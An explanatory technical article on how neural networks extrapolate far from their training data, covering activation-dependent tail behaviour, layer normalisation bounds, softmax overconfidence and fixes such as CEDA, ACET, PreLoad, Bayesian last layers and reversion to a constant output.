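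The ReLU result also shows that "continue the local trend" shouldn't be taken too literally. The network's tail was considerably steeper than the true curve at year two. A straight line continuing from that point at the curve's slope, 18 mm a year, would reach about 210 mm at year ten.

Adding the governing equation to the training loss doesn't correct the output far from the data. In the same paper, a physics-informed neural network, whose loss also penalises violations of a known equation, learned the motion of a damped oscillator. It had tanh units and was trained on ten measurements, with the penalty applied at 30 points in the first second. The network reproduced the oscillation throughout that second, then drifted, and had lost the oscillation by the end of the next second. The penalty constrains the network only near those 30 points, so beyond them the architecture again determines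 the output.

### Why GELU networks grow on both sides

The GELU returns xΦ(x), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. It is common in Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. For large positive x it is almost exactly x (at x = 3 it returns 2.996), and for large negative x it approaches 0. A network of GELUs need not share this shape, growing without bound on one side and flattening out on the other.

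Rocha and colleagues show why this is wrong. A hidden unit receives wx + b instead of x, so a unit with a negative input weight is a mirror image, flat on the right and growing on the left. The simplest case has two units with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights of 1. Because Φ(−x) = 1 − Φ(x), their sum is

xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1)

The bracket approaches 1 on the right and −1 on the left, so the sum approaches |x| and grows on both sides.

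A trained network with more units does the same. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with 64 GELU units on x² between −3 and 3. After training, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The method for calculating a ReLU network's tail slope gave +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, compared with the target's slopes of +6 and −6 at the ends of the data. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, whereas x² is 40,000 at both.

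They repeated the experiment with widths from 4 to 128 units and three random seeds, and the outputs of 14 of the 15 networks grew on both sides. In the exception, which fitted the data poorly, every input weight was positive, so all its units switched off on the left and its output there returned to the output bias.

An exception like this should be rare in a large network. If the signs of the input weights were random, four weights would all be positive one time in sixteen, but 64 weights would almost never all be positive. This estimate is rough, because training can change signs and fitting an even function such as x² favours having both. It still suggests that the output usually grows on both sides for asymmetrical targets too, since a tail is flat only if all its units are off or their slopes cancel.

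SiLU (also called Swish), which returns x times sigmoid(x), has the same limits. Ziomek and colleagues show that for either activation φ, φ(λx)/λ approaches ReLU(x) as λ grows. The main practical difference from a ReLU network is that the tail curves gradually towards a straight line, without a sharp last corner.

Between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed x² more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did, but users can infer little from this about accuracy at larger distances. At x = 200, the GELU network's error is 97% of the target and a sigmoid plateau's is 99.9%, so neither output would be useful.

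### Sine and polynomial units

A network with one hidden layer of sine units, c + Σ aᵢ sin(wᵢx + bᵢ), oscillates forever and stays within Σ|aᵢ| of c. This is the right behaviour if the target repeats and training has found its frequencies, but the effect of a small frequency error grows with distance. If a frequency is 1% too high, the output is half a cycle out of step after 50 cycles and peaks where the target has a trough. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, who proved that ReLU tails are straight, proposed that networks for periodic data use the activation x + sin²x, which adds a steady rise to the wave.

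Polynomial units make the output grow faster than a straight line. If each hidden layer squares its inputs, a network with L hidden layers is a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ. If the true function is x², one such layer can represent it exactly and be correct at any distance. But a small unwanted term of higher degree can cause large errors far from the training data. An extra 0.001x³ changes the output by at most 0.027 between −3 and 3, but by 8,000 at x = 200. In the infinitely wide networks that Ziomek and colleagues study, if each activation scales as the nth power of its input, the neural tangent kernel Θ grows as distance to the power nᴸ. With a squared ReLU (n = 2) and three hidden layers, Θ grows as the eighth power of distance.

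### What layer normalisation does to a large input

Almost all modern networks contain normalisation layers, according to *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, 2025). For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a layer's numbers and divides the results by their standard deviation. Many networks then multiply by learned constants, which are the same for every input.

Suppose a first layer computes the three numbers t + 1, 2t and −3t for an input at distance t. After normalisation they are 0.49, 0.90 and −1.39 at t = 10, and 0.47, 0.92 and −1.39 at t = 100. The later layers receive almost the same numbers, so the output barely changes. As t grows, the fixed parts of the sums (here the 1) have less effect, and the normalised numbers come to depend only on the direction of the input.

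*Re-Examining LayerNorm* points out that the core of layer normalisation, scaling a vector to a fixed length, has the shape of a sigmoid in one dimension. Layer normalisation therefore works like a saturating activation applied to a whole layer at once, so the output levels off along each direction even if every hidden unit is a ReLU.

Normalisation keeps the output from growing with the input only if every route from input to output passes through it. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it back in. If a skip connection carries the raw input around the only normalisation step, the output can grow again.

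Batch normalisation does not bound the output of a trained network. During training it uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, but afterwards it uses fixed values stored from training. Subtracting one constant and dividing by another is an affine step, so the output of a ReLU network with batch normalisation still changes linearly far from the training data. Rescaling the inputs with fixed constants does not change this either.

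*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) studies a related quantity, the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. The paper proves that each normalisation step reduces this constant when the inputs to the normalisation layers have large variance, and that the reductions multiply as steps are added. But layer normalisation can make a network more sensitive to changes in its input when the values in a layer are nearly equal, because dividing by a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, magnifies differences a hundredfold.

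### The theorem for very wide networks

We can't tell how high the plateaus are just from knowing that the output levels off in each direction. Ziomek and colleagues give an upper limit on the plateaus' height for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence. The limit applies to the average output over random starting weights.

The proof that an unnormalised network's output can grow without limit assumes a training set in which every pair of inputs makes an acute angle and at least one target is not zero. With ReLU units, Θ(x, xᵢ) then grows in proportion to distance for every training input xᵢ as x moves outwards in the direction of any one of them, and the proof shows that the growing terms cannot all cancel. Raw pixel values are never negative, so images almost always meet the angle condition. Inputs centred on zero usually don't, and in very high dimensions most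 pairs of them are nearly perpendicular. The condition is sufficient for unlimited growth but not necessary, so a network's output may still grow without limit when its training data don't meet it.

A single layer-normalisation step anywhere in the network keeps the kernel value Θ(x, x) below some constant C for every input x. Without it, a small change to a first-layer weight shifts the output in proportion to the size of the input, so training moves the outputs for distant inputs most. Layer normalisation cancels this growth by dividing by a standard deviation that also grows in proportion to the size of the input.

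If the normalisation comes directly after the first linear layer, Θ(x, x′) depends only on a slightly softened version of the cosine of the angle between x and x′. As x moves out along a line, this cosine approaches a fixed value, so the kernel levels off. By contrast, the kernel of a plain ReLU network grows, and the exponential kernel of a Gaussian process fades to zero. The average output therefore approaches a constant in each direction, which need not be the prior mean.

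The limit on the output follows in a few steps. Any kernel can be written as an inner product, Θ(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′), where ψ(x) is a possibly infinite list of features. The average trained output is then m(x) = ψ(x)·h, where h = Σ αᵢψ(xᵢ) and α = Θ(X, X)⁻¹Y. Kernel theory calls this the reproducing property. With n training examples, and with λ_min for the smallest eigenvalue of Θ(X, X):

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |m(x)| ≤ ‖ψ(x)‖·‖h‖.
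2. The first factor is √Θ(x, x), which is at most √C.
3. The square of the second factor is YᵀΘ(X, X)⁻¹Y, which is at most ‖Y‖²/λ_min.
4. ‖Y‖² is at most n·max|y|².

Together these give

|m(x)| ≤ max|y| · √(nC/λ_min)

No x appears on the right-hand side, so the bound holds at any distance.

Theorem 3.3 in the paper gives a different constant, n·√(C·max|y|/λ_min), which cannot be right in general, because doubling every target doubles the average output but raises this bound by a factor of only √2. A network with normalisation after the first layer, trained on a single example with target 100, is a counterexample. Θ(x, x) equals C everywhere, so λ_min is also C and the bound is √100 = 10, but the trained network outputs 100 at that example. The proof bounds the length of the target vector by √(n·max|y|) instead of √n·max|y|. Moving max|y| outside the square root makes the formula valid, though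 looser than the bound above by a factor of √n. The error does not affect the conclusion that a finite bound exists.

Even the corrected bound can be very loose. With 10,000 examples and C equal to 100 times λ_min, it allows outputs a thousand times as large as the largest target. It also becomes very large when two training inputs are nearly identical, because λ_min is then close to zero. Stopping after the third quantity in the list gives the tighter limit √(C·YᵀΘ(X, X)⁻¹Y). For two nearly identical inputs with the same target y, this is close to |y|. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that their bound describes the worst case, but they also present it as a safety certificate for critical tasks. If the task were steering, a limit of a thousand times the largest steering command would do little to show that the network is safe.

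The guarantee covers GELU, SiLU and most other popular activations as well as ReLU. It also covers other architectures, including those with convolutions and attention, if they begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. The limit applies to the average over starting weights, so a single trained network can exceed it.

### Why the guarantee needs training

Proposition 3.4 in the same paper shows that the architecture alone gives no such limit. A small version of its construction makes the reason clear. Suppose earlier layers have computed a number z that should reach the output unchanged. A linear layer turns z into four numbers: 1/ε, z, −z and −1/ε. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is √((1/ε² + z²)/2). After normalisation, the next layer can recombine and rescale them to return

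z / √(1 + ε²z²)

With ε = 0.001, this differs from z by at most about 0.00001 while z is between −3 and 3, and it levels off only near 1,000. The two large constants dominate the standard deviation, which barely changes until z is about as large as they are. Making ε smaller both raises the plateau, without limit, and improves the fit to the data.

Each finite network with layer normalisation on every path from input to output has a bounded output, but no single bound holds for all the weights that fit the training data equally well. The theorem rules out the extreme weights only under its assumptions about width and training, so for any other network it is safest to measure the plateau.

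### What the experiments found

For the sinusoid, line and parabola mentioned earlier, Ziomek and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and averaged the results over five seeds. The output levelled off soon after the data ended, whether they put layer normalisation before the first hidden layer, the last or both. They also plotted the finite networks' kernels for inputs between −25 and 25. Without normalisation, the kernel values kept rising with the size of the inputs and were orders of magnitude higher than with it. With normalisation, they levelled off quickly in a chessboard pattern, high when two inputs had the same sign and low when the signs differed. This fits the theory, since a one-dimensional input has only two directions.

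The second experiment used 45,730 protein structures, each described by nine physical and chemical measurements. The target was a measure of how far atom positions differ between two structures. The researchers trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the test set's average.

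| Model | R² on smaller proteins | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, no normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| With layer normalisation (three placements) | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

On the larger proteins, the unnormalised network made more extreme predictions, and its errors rose fastest with surface area. Ziomek and colleagues conclude that normalised networks had smaller errors because their predictions were less extreme. This is probably part of the reason, but XGBoost did worse than the unnormalised network even though its output, like a normalised network's, is bounded. An ordinary ensemble of decision trees returns a constant beyond its outermost split. This suggests that the error also depends on the value at which predictions level off.

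The third experiment estimated people's ages from face photographs. The networks learned from people whom the dataset labels White, Black, Asian or Indian, and the test used people it labels "Others". A fixed, pretrained image network extracted features from each photograph, and two trainable layers of 128 ReLU units turned them into an age. With layer normalisation at the first trainable layer, the average R² over 250 seeds was 0.68 on the groups seen in training and 0.47 on the new group. With normalisation at both layers, it was 0.66 and 0.42. Normalisation at the second layer alone did less well on the new group, but still clearly better than no normalisation.

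The 95% confidence interval for the average of 0.42 is plus or minus 0.05, which with 250 seeds implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 between networks. A single network could therefore do much better or much worse than average. The theorem also may not explain the improvement. Its advantage over a plain network appears when the input becomes large, but faces from a new group, though unfamiliar in content, have pixel values no larger than those of other faces.

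### From architecture to far output

The table gives the usual behaviour of a trained network with an unrestricted output as its raw input grows along a straight line.

| Architecture | Far output | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no normalisation | A straight line | Output weight times input weight, summed over the units that stay on (one hidden layer) |
| GELU or SiLU, no normalisation | Approaches a straight line, nearly always on both sides | The same sum |
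| ReLU with batch normalisation | A straight line | The same sum, rescaled by stored constants |
| Tanh or sigmoid | A plateau for each direction | The output bias plus the contributions of the saturated units |
| Sine | Oscillation between fixed limits | The learned frequencies and output weights |
| Polynomial | A power of the distance | The highest-degree term that remains |
| ReLU or GELU with layer normalisation on every route | A plateau for each direction | The trained weights and the direction of the input |

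A bounded output can still be wrong. When Ziomek and colleagues used a straight line as the target, their normalised networks levelled off while the line continued, and the unnormalised network was the better choice. They say that layer normalisation does not solve extrapolation. A limit on a steering command can prevent a violent turn, but the car may still turn too little or the wrong way.

A bounded error can also be harder to notice. Rocha and colleagues observe that a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than an output that is clearly diverging. An engineer who knows the soil would probably question a settlement forecast of 290 mm, but could easily accept one of 60 mm and design the building for about 40 mm too little.

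## Why class probabilities become near-certain far from the data

Class probabilities are bounded, but the raw scores behind them need not be. A classifier's last layer returns one such score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is its logit minus the other's.

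Suppose the earlier steering network chose between two actions, "right" and "left", and its output z were the logit for "right" minus the logit for "left". For offsets above 0.5 metres, z = −1.5x + 0.25. At x = 1, where the recordings end, z is −1.25 and "right" has a probability of about 22%. At x = 10, z is −14.75 and the probability is about 1 in 2.5 million. Any policy that chooses among discrete actions through a softmax uses the same formula.

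The policy can be nearly certain even when it steers the wrong way. Left is the sensible direction here, but with the extra unit 3·ReLU(x − 2) described earlier, z is 9.25 at x = 10, and the policy steers right with a probability of 99.99%.

### One logit outgrows the others

Hein and colleagues prove the general result as Theorem 3.1. In each flat region of a ReLU network, the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, and V has one row per class. Suppose no region's V contains two identical rows. Then for almost every input x, the probability of some class tends to 1 as x is multiplied by a growing factor α. The proof has four steps:

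1. By the lemma about rays, αx eventually stays in one region, so V and a no longer change.
2. The logit of class k is then α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. Let k* be the class with the largest v_k·x.
3. Two classes can tie only if (v_k − v_l)·x = 0. Because the rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this form a flat slice of zero volume, and there are finitely many such slices. "Almost every" excludes them.
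4. The probability of k* is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(v_l − v_k*)·x + a_l − a_k*)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Every exponent tends to minus infinity, so the probability tends to 1.

Two identical rows would mean that the logits of two classes change identically with the input throughout a region. Hein and colleagues find this hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant in that region. This can happen if every unit in the last hidden layer is off, which leaves each logit at its bias. Identical rows also affect only the region where they occur, and they don't matter if both classes are losing ones, because the proof needs only a single winning class.

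The theorem doesn't specify how far from the data the network becomes near-certain, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the probability of the network's top class reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for one trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN).

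Class probabilities can become near-certain even when only part of the input grows. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, consider a network that predicts a patient's stage of dementia from a brain scan and its date. As the date increases, the scan's contribution to the first layer stays fixed and acts like an extra bias, so the theorem applies to the date alone. Their corollary requires the rows of V to differ, but the proof needs them to differ in their entries for the inputs that grow. For example, a network that ignored the date would be equally confident about the same scan whether it was dated 2008 or 2025.

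*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalisation prevents the highest class probability from converging to 1 far from the data, because the logits stay bounded. Bounded logits can still produce very high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 10 between the logits gives the more likely class a probability of 99.995%.

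### Why temperature and thresholds miss these inputs

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, usually chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. The gaps between logits then grow more slowly, but they still grow. With T = 2, the steering policy is as certain at 19.8 metres as it was at 10 metres without scaling.

A reject option, which declines to answer when confidence is below a threshold, does no better. In the steering example, confidence never exceeds 78% within the recordings and passes 90% at about 1.6 metres, so a 90% threshold would reject every input within the recordings and accept every input beyond that distance. Most classifiers have much higher confidence on their training data than this one, but far enough from the data their confidence still passes any threshold below 100%.

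*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) measured confidence far from the training data on four two-class image tasks, using noise images multiplied by 100. Average confidence was 98.8% to 100% without temperature scaling and 95.9% to 100% with it.

### Classifiers that return to uniform probabilities

In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each hidden unit responds only near one training input x_l. The logits are

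f_k(x) = Σ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where γ sets how fast the response fades and the α_kl are learned weights. Far from all the training inputs, every logit approaches zero, the gaps close, and each of the K classes gets a probability of 1/K. Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues says how far is enough. Every probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training input is at least

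(1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

Here A is the largest difference between two classes' weights, summed over the training inputs. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is only 2.6. The network returns to uniform probabilities by default, but adding a separate constant to each class's logit would make it return to others, such as the frequency of each class.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, give a ReLU classifier the same property. They fit one density, p_in, to the training images and another, p_out, to a broad collection of other images. Both are mixtures of Gaussians. The final probability is a weighted average of the classifier's answer and a uniform one:

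P(class k) = (p_in(x)·softmax_k(x) + λ·p_out(x)/K) / (p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x))

The constant λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs and is set to 1. If every Gaussian in p_out is wider than every Gaussian in p_in, then p_in shrinks faster than p_out far from the data, and the probabilities return to 1/K. The softmax output cannot exceed 1, so it cannot offset its shrinking weight. For example, take one input dimension and one Gaussian in each density, with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 for p_in and 2 for p_out. At a distance of 5 from the centre, the softmax output has a weight of about 0.0002.

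The averaging lowers confidence but never changes which class ranks first. It also lets Meinke and Hein calculate an upper limit on confidence for all inputs in a ball around a given input. When they searched such balls for the most confident image, the other detection methods they tested failed on at least some datasets. The method's weakness is that it judges distance from the data using two rather crude densities over the raw input, so a strange image with a high density under p_in keeps its high confidence.

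### What changes for images

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. But its construction can still be used to find overconfident images. When Hein and colleagues clipped every pixel of their multiplied noise images back into the permitted range, ordinarily trained networks gave more than 95% confidence on 98.7% to 99.9% of the clipped images. At the house-number network's median factor of 28, clipping sets about 96% of the pixel values to their maximum, so the typical image is almost blank.

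Networks usually assign lower confidence to images with unfamiliar content than to familiar ones, but that confidence is often still high. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on images of house numbers.

The architecture doesn't determine what the network outputs for inputs inside the pixel range, so training can change those outputs. Hein and colleagues use a method they call confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), which adds noise images to the training data and penalises the largest class probability on them. This pushes the network towards giving every class the same probability on noise. They make the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. Noise images make up half of each training batch.

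Their second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the version on which the network is most confident, then applies the penalty to that version. It repeats the search before each update and can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where uniform probabilities would mean 10%.

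| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, other classes) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Neither method raised the classification error, which was 8.9% for ordinary training and CEDA and 8.4% for ACET. CEDA lowered the network's confidence on the noise images, but the network was still confident on some images close to them. ACET removed most of those cases too. Neither method made any difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training images.

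ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem holds for them too. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 for house numbers, and stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. For digits, where it had been 1.5, it rose to 3 × 10¹⁵, which no real input would reach. Training on noise can therefore make networks become near-certain only much farther from the data, but how much farther varies greatly between datasets.

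### An extra class that grows faster

A more obvious fix is to add a class for "none of these" and train it on unrelated images. Far from the data, its logit becomes linear like the others, so the class wins only in directions where its slope is the largest. Rashid and colleagues tested this with noise images multiplied by 10,000, using a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the extra-class network accepted an average of 20% of the far images over five runs, with an error of ±20 percentage points. One run that accepted everything and four that accepted nothing would give these figures, so the outcome probably depended on the random seed.

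PreLoad, a method from Rashid and colleagues, makes the logit of an extra class grow faster than the others. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features that enter the last layer, while the extra logit is a weighted sum of their squares, with only positive weights. Along a ray on which the features grow in proportion to distance t, the ordinary logits grow like t and the extra one like t². They prove that with this method the probability of an ordinary class can never tend to 1, and that in a ReLU network the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction.

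The learned weights determine where the extra class's logit becomes the largest. If the largest ordinary logit is 1.5t and the extra one is 0.1t², the extra one is larger once t exceeds 15. If the extra one is 0.001t², t must exceed 1,500. The guarantee also depends on the features growing, so it doesn't cover a strange photograph whose features are of ordinary size.

In the tests at 10,000, PreLoad accepted none of the far images on any of five datasets, whereas ordinary networks accepted at least 99%. The squares made little difference on realistic unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, PreLoad accepted 25.9% of these images, the plain extra class 27.5% and an ordinary network 77.2%. Most of the improvement over the ordinary network evidently came from training on 300,000 unrelated images. A method that fits Gaussians to the network's features accepted none of the far images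 but 66% of the realistic ones. A good result on very large inputs is therefore poor evidence that a detector will catch unfamiliar content.

### Averaging over many possible slopes

Bayesian methods average the class probabilities over many plausible sets of weights instead of modifying the logits. Kristiadi and colleagues do this for the last layer only. After ordinary training, they use the Laplace approximation to replace that layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained values. The distribution is narrow for a weight if changing it would sharply raise the training loss, and wider otherwise, up to a limit set by an assumed prior variance.

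Far from the data, each draw from this distribution gives one class a probability near 100%, but that class can differ between draws. If the steering slope has a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, 93% of draws have a negative slope, and the average probability of "left" tends to 93% instead of 100%. With a standard deviation of 0.3, only about 3 draws in 10 million have a positive slope, so averaging changes almost nothing.

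Theorem 2.4 in the same paper makes this precise for two classes, using the approximation

z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

where m is the mean of the logit gap and v is its variance. Both m and √v grow in proportion to distance, so z approaches a constant and confidence stays below 1. The limit is close to 50% only if the last-layer weights are uncertain enough relative to their size.

On the four two-class tasks, average confidence on the multiplied noise fell to between 50.6% and 67.5%. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 94.5% or more to between 66.7% and 80.7%. With ten classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, average confidence was 17.4% for CIFAR-10 but 99.9% for digits, a complete failure on the simplest dataset. Treating every layer's weights as uncertain lowered the digits figure to 55.6% but took much more computation. The researchers had also chosen the prior variance partly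 to lower confidence on random noise, so multiplied noise is a rather easy test.

In a sequel, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) make the variance grow faster by adding a random function built from infinitely many ReLU units, whose switching points are spread evenly outwards from the data. At distance x, a unit that switched on at c contributes (x − c)² to the variance, and adding these up over all c from 0 to x gives x³/3. The mean still grows linearly, so z shrinks like 1/√x and the probabilities return to uniform, with any number of classes. The return can be slow. With a mean of 1.5x and a variance of x³/3, confidence is about 79% at x = 10, 60% at 100 and 53% at 1,000. The added variance is almost zero near the data, so adding the function to an already trained Bayesian network changes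 its predictions there only slightly.

A recent study by Hoffmann and Klein tested the last-layer method on realistic data. In a simulation with ten disease stages, accuracy fell from 78% within the training period to 14% outside it. Outside the training period, the Bayesian last layer reduced calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.64 to 0.39. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence fell from about 78% to about 53%, still far above their 14% accuracy.

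In the test on real patients, the networks were trained on scans from 2005 to 2008. The last-layer method reduced the calibration error from 0.52 to 0.38 on 92 scans from 2016 to 2022, and from 0.55 to 0.34 on 11 scans from 2023 to 2025. A network that also received each patient's earlier scans and diagnoses had errors of 0.22 and 0.28 in these two periods without a Bayesian step, and 0.18 in both with one. Adding the patient's history therefore reduced the error more than accounting for uncertainty about the weights did.

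### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

An ensemble is a set of networks that differ only in their random seed, and people often treat disagreement among its members as a warning. As with the Bayesian draws, each member of a classifier ensemble is nearly certain far from the data, so the average probability of a class approaches the share of members that favour it. If all members favour the same class, the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network.

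We have good reason to expect the members of an ensemble to agree, because in the earlier formula for very wide networks they differ only through their starting functions. Their disagreement therefore doesn't measure any error they all share.

Rocha and colleagues tested this on regression tasks, where disagreement is easy to compare with error. One target was a radial chirp, sin(x² + y²), a wave whose ripples get closer together further out. They trained an ensemble of six networks on 1,200 points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and tested it at distances of 2.2 to 4. The target stays between −1 and 1, but the ensemble's error was above 4, and its disagreement was less than a quarter of that. On a second target, 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, every member of an ensemble of ReLU networks continued in a straight line in the same direction. The ensemble's error at unseen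 distances was 2.42, and its disagreement was only 9% of that.

Distance to the nearest training point flags these inputs as unfamiliar, but Rocha and colleagues argue that it is a poor guide to whether the training data determine the answer. The chirp repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π, so the training data already contain the answer for 56.3% of the distant test points. These points were on average further from the training data than the other test points, and the ensemble disagreed more about them. A program that searched over formulas recovered the chirp exactly and predicted these points almost perfectly, so a distance warning would have been a false alarm for someone using that program.

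The warning would have been correct for a user of the ensemble. The ensemble's error was 4.43 on the points that the formula determines and 4.21 on the rest, so refusing to answer was right for both. Distance from the data can be used to judge when to distrust a model that has no rule for continuing beyond the data, but not whether another model would have had such a rule.

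## When outputs fall back to a constant instead

The theorems about runaway outputs and near-certain classes concern inputs that grow without limit. A photograph can also move away from the training data without growing, for instance when someone blurs it, adds noise or replaces it with a sketch. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text, move further from the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant. This constant is often close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network ignored its input. They call this drift "reversion to the OCS".

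For training targets y₁ to y_N and a loss L, the optimal constant solution (OCS) is the constant c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ), so its value depends on the loss.

| Loss | What the network outputs | OCS |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | Each class's share of the training labels |
| Squared error | A number | The mean target |
| Gaussian likelihood | A mean μ and a variance σ² | The mean target, and the variance of all the targets around it |

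The Gaussian loss is log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ², so a network can lower it by predicting a small variance only where its mean is accurate. Suppose half the flats in a training set sold for €200,000 and half for €400,000. The optimal constant solution (OCS) is then a mean of €300,000 with a standard deviation of €100,000, even if the network can predict the price of each familiar flat to within €10,000. As the network reverted to the OCS, its predicted standard deviation would therefore grow. A network trained with squared error would also drift towards €300,000, but its output would include no measure of uncertainty.

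Researchers can calculate the OCS before training, as they can the prior mean of a Gaussian process. But nothing guarantees that a network will return to the OCS as a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean, so the evidence that networks do this has to come from experiments.

### The evidence

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each on data that differed from its training set. The test data included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, clip art of furniture, skin lesions from patients in other countries, blurred faces and Amazon reviews by new users. The image models were convolutional networks, and the review model was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

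They used a second model to measure how much each test set differed from the training data. For images, a pretrained network turned each picture into features, and a linear classifier learned to tell training pictures from test pictures. The "OOD score" is the average probability the classifier gives that a test picture comes from the test set. It is 0.5 if the classifier can't tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the OCS fairly consistently across the three losses, both kinds of architecture, and both natural and artificial changes to the data.

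The Gaussian models provide the most convincing evidence that outputs approach the optimal constant solution (OCS), because their predicted variance increased on inputs less like the training data, which shrinking outputs cannot explain. The CIFAR-10 evidence is weaker because the dataset's ten classes are equally common. Its OCS under cross-entropy is therefore 10% for each class, which any classifier would approach if its logits shrank toward zero.

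The text result is weaker. DistilBERT was the only transformer tested, and to make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the new users' reviews that the model had misclassified. A classifier tends to give less confident outputs when it is wrong, so the outputs on these reviews would probably be closer to the label frequencies even without a shift.

Kang and colleagues point out that a test set made up of one unusual kind of training example would get a high OOD score, even though the network has learned to handle such examples. The score also can't rise above 1, so it can't rank test sets that the classifier already separates perfectly.

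The drift can also stop far short of the OCS. On images of house numbers, Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still had an average confidence of 80%, whereas full reversion to the OCS would have lowered it to 10%.

### Why the input's effect fades

Kang and colleagues explain reversion in four steps, where φ(x) stands for the features entering a layer and W for that layer's weight matrix:

1. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions, which are largely the ones that the features of training inputs occupy.
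2. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so Wφ(x) is smaller.
3. The loss compounds from layer to layer, so less and less of the input's effect reaches the output.
4. The biases are the same for every input, so the output ends up depending mostly on them.

Suppose a network sorts scans into "ill" and "healthy", and 20% of the training labels are "ill". Its only bias is −1.39 at the output, which corresponds to a probability of 20%. A familiar scan of an ill patient adds 4 to the bias, giving a logit of 2.61 and a probability of 93%. If each of three layers passes on only a quarter as much from an unfamiliar scan, the 4 shrinks to 0.06, and the probability is 21%.

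Kang and colleagues measured these steps on rotated digits and on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. In the later layers, Wφ(x) shrank as the rotation or noise increased, and a smaller share of the features lay in the main directions of W. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same pattern on sketches and artistic renditions. The researchers then set Wφ(x) to zero at a late layer, so that only the biases from that layer onwards determined the output. The resulting output closely matched the OCS for both a cross-entropy model and a squared-error model.

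That match doesn't follow from the four steps. With squared error, training moves the output bias until the average error is zero, so the bias equals the mean target minus the features' average contribution. If the mean age in a set of faces is 35 and the features add 20 on average, the bias is 15. For a face whose features vanished, the network would then predict an age of 15 instead of the OCS of 35. The bias equals the OCS only if the features' average contribution is close to zero, which has to be checked for each network.

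### What the theory proves

The theory in the same paper covers deep ReLU networks without biases, trained on two classes with infinitesimal steps. Such training tends to produce weight matrices close to rank one, so each passes on little more than a single direction. By Theorem 4.1, if the features of unfamiliar inputs have almost no component along that direction at even one layer, the final output is small, up to a remainder that depends on the network's depth. Kang and colleagues hypothesise, but don't prove, that unfamiliar features meet this condition, reasoning that training never adjusted the network for those inputs.

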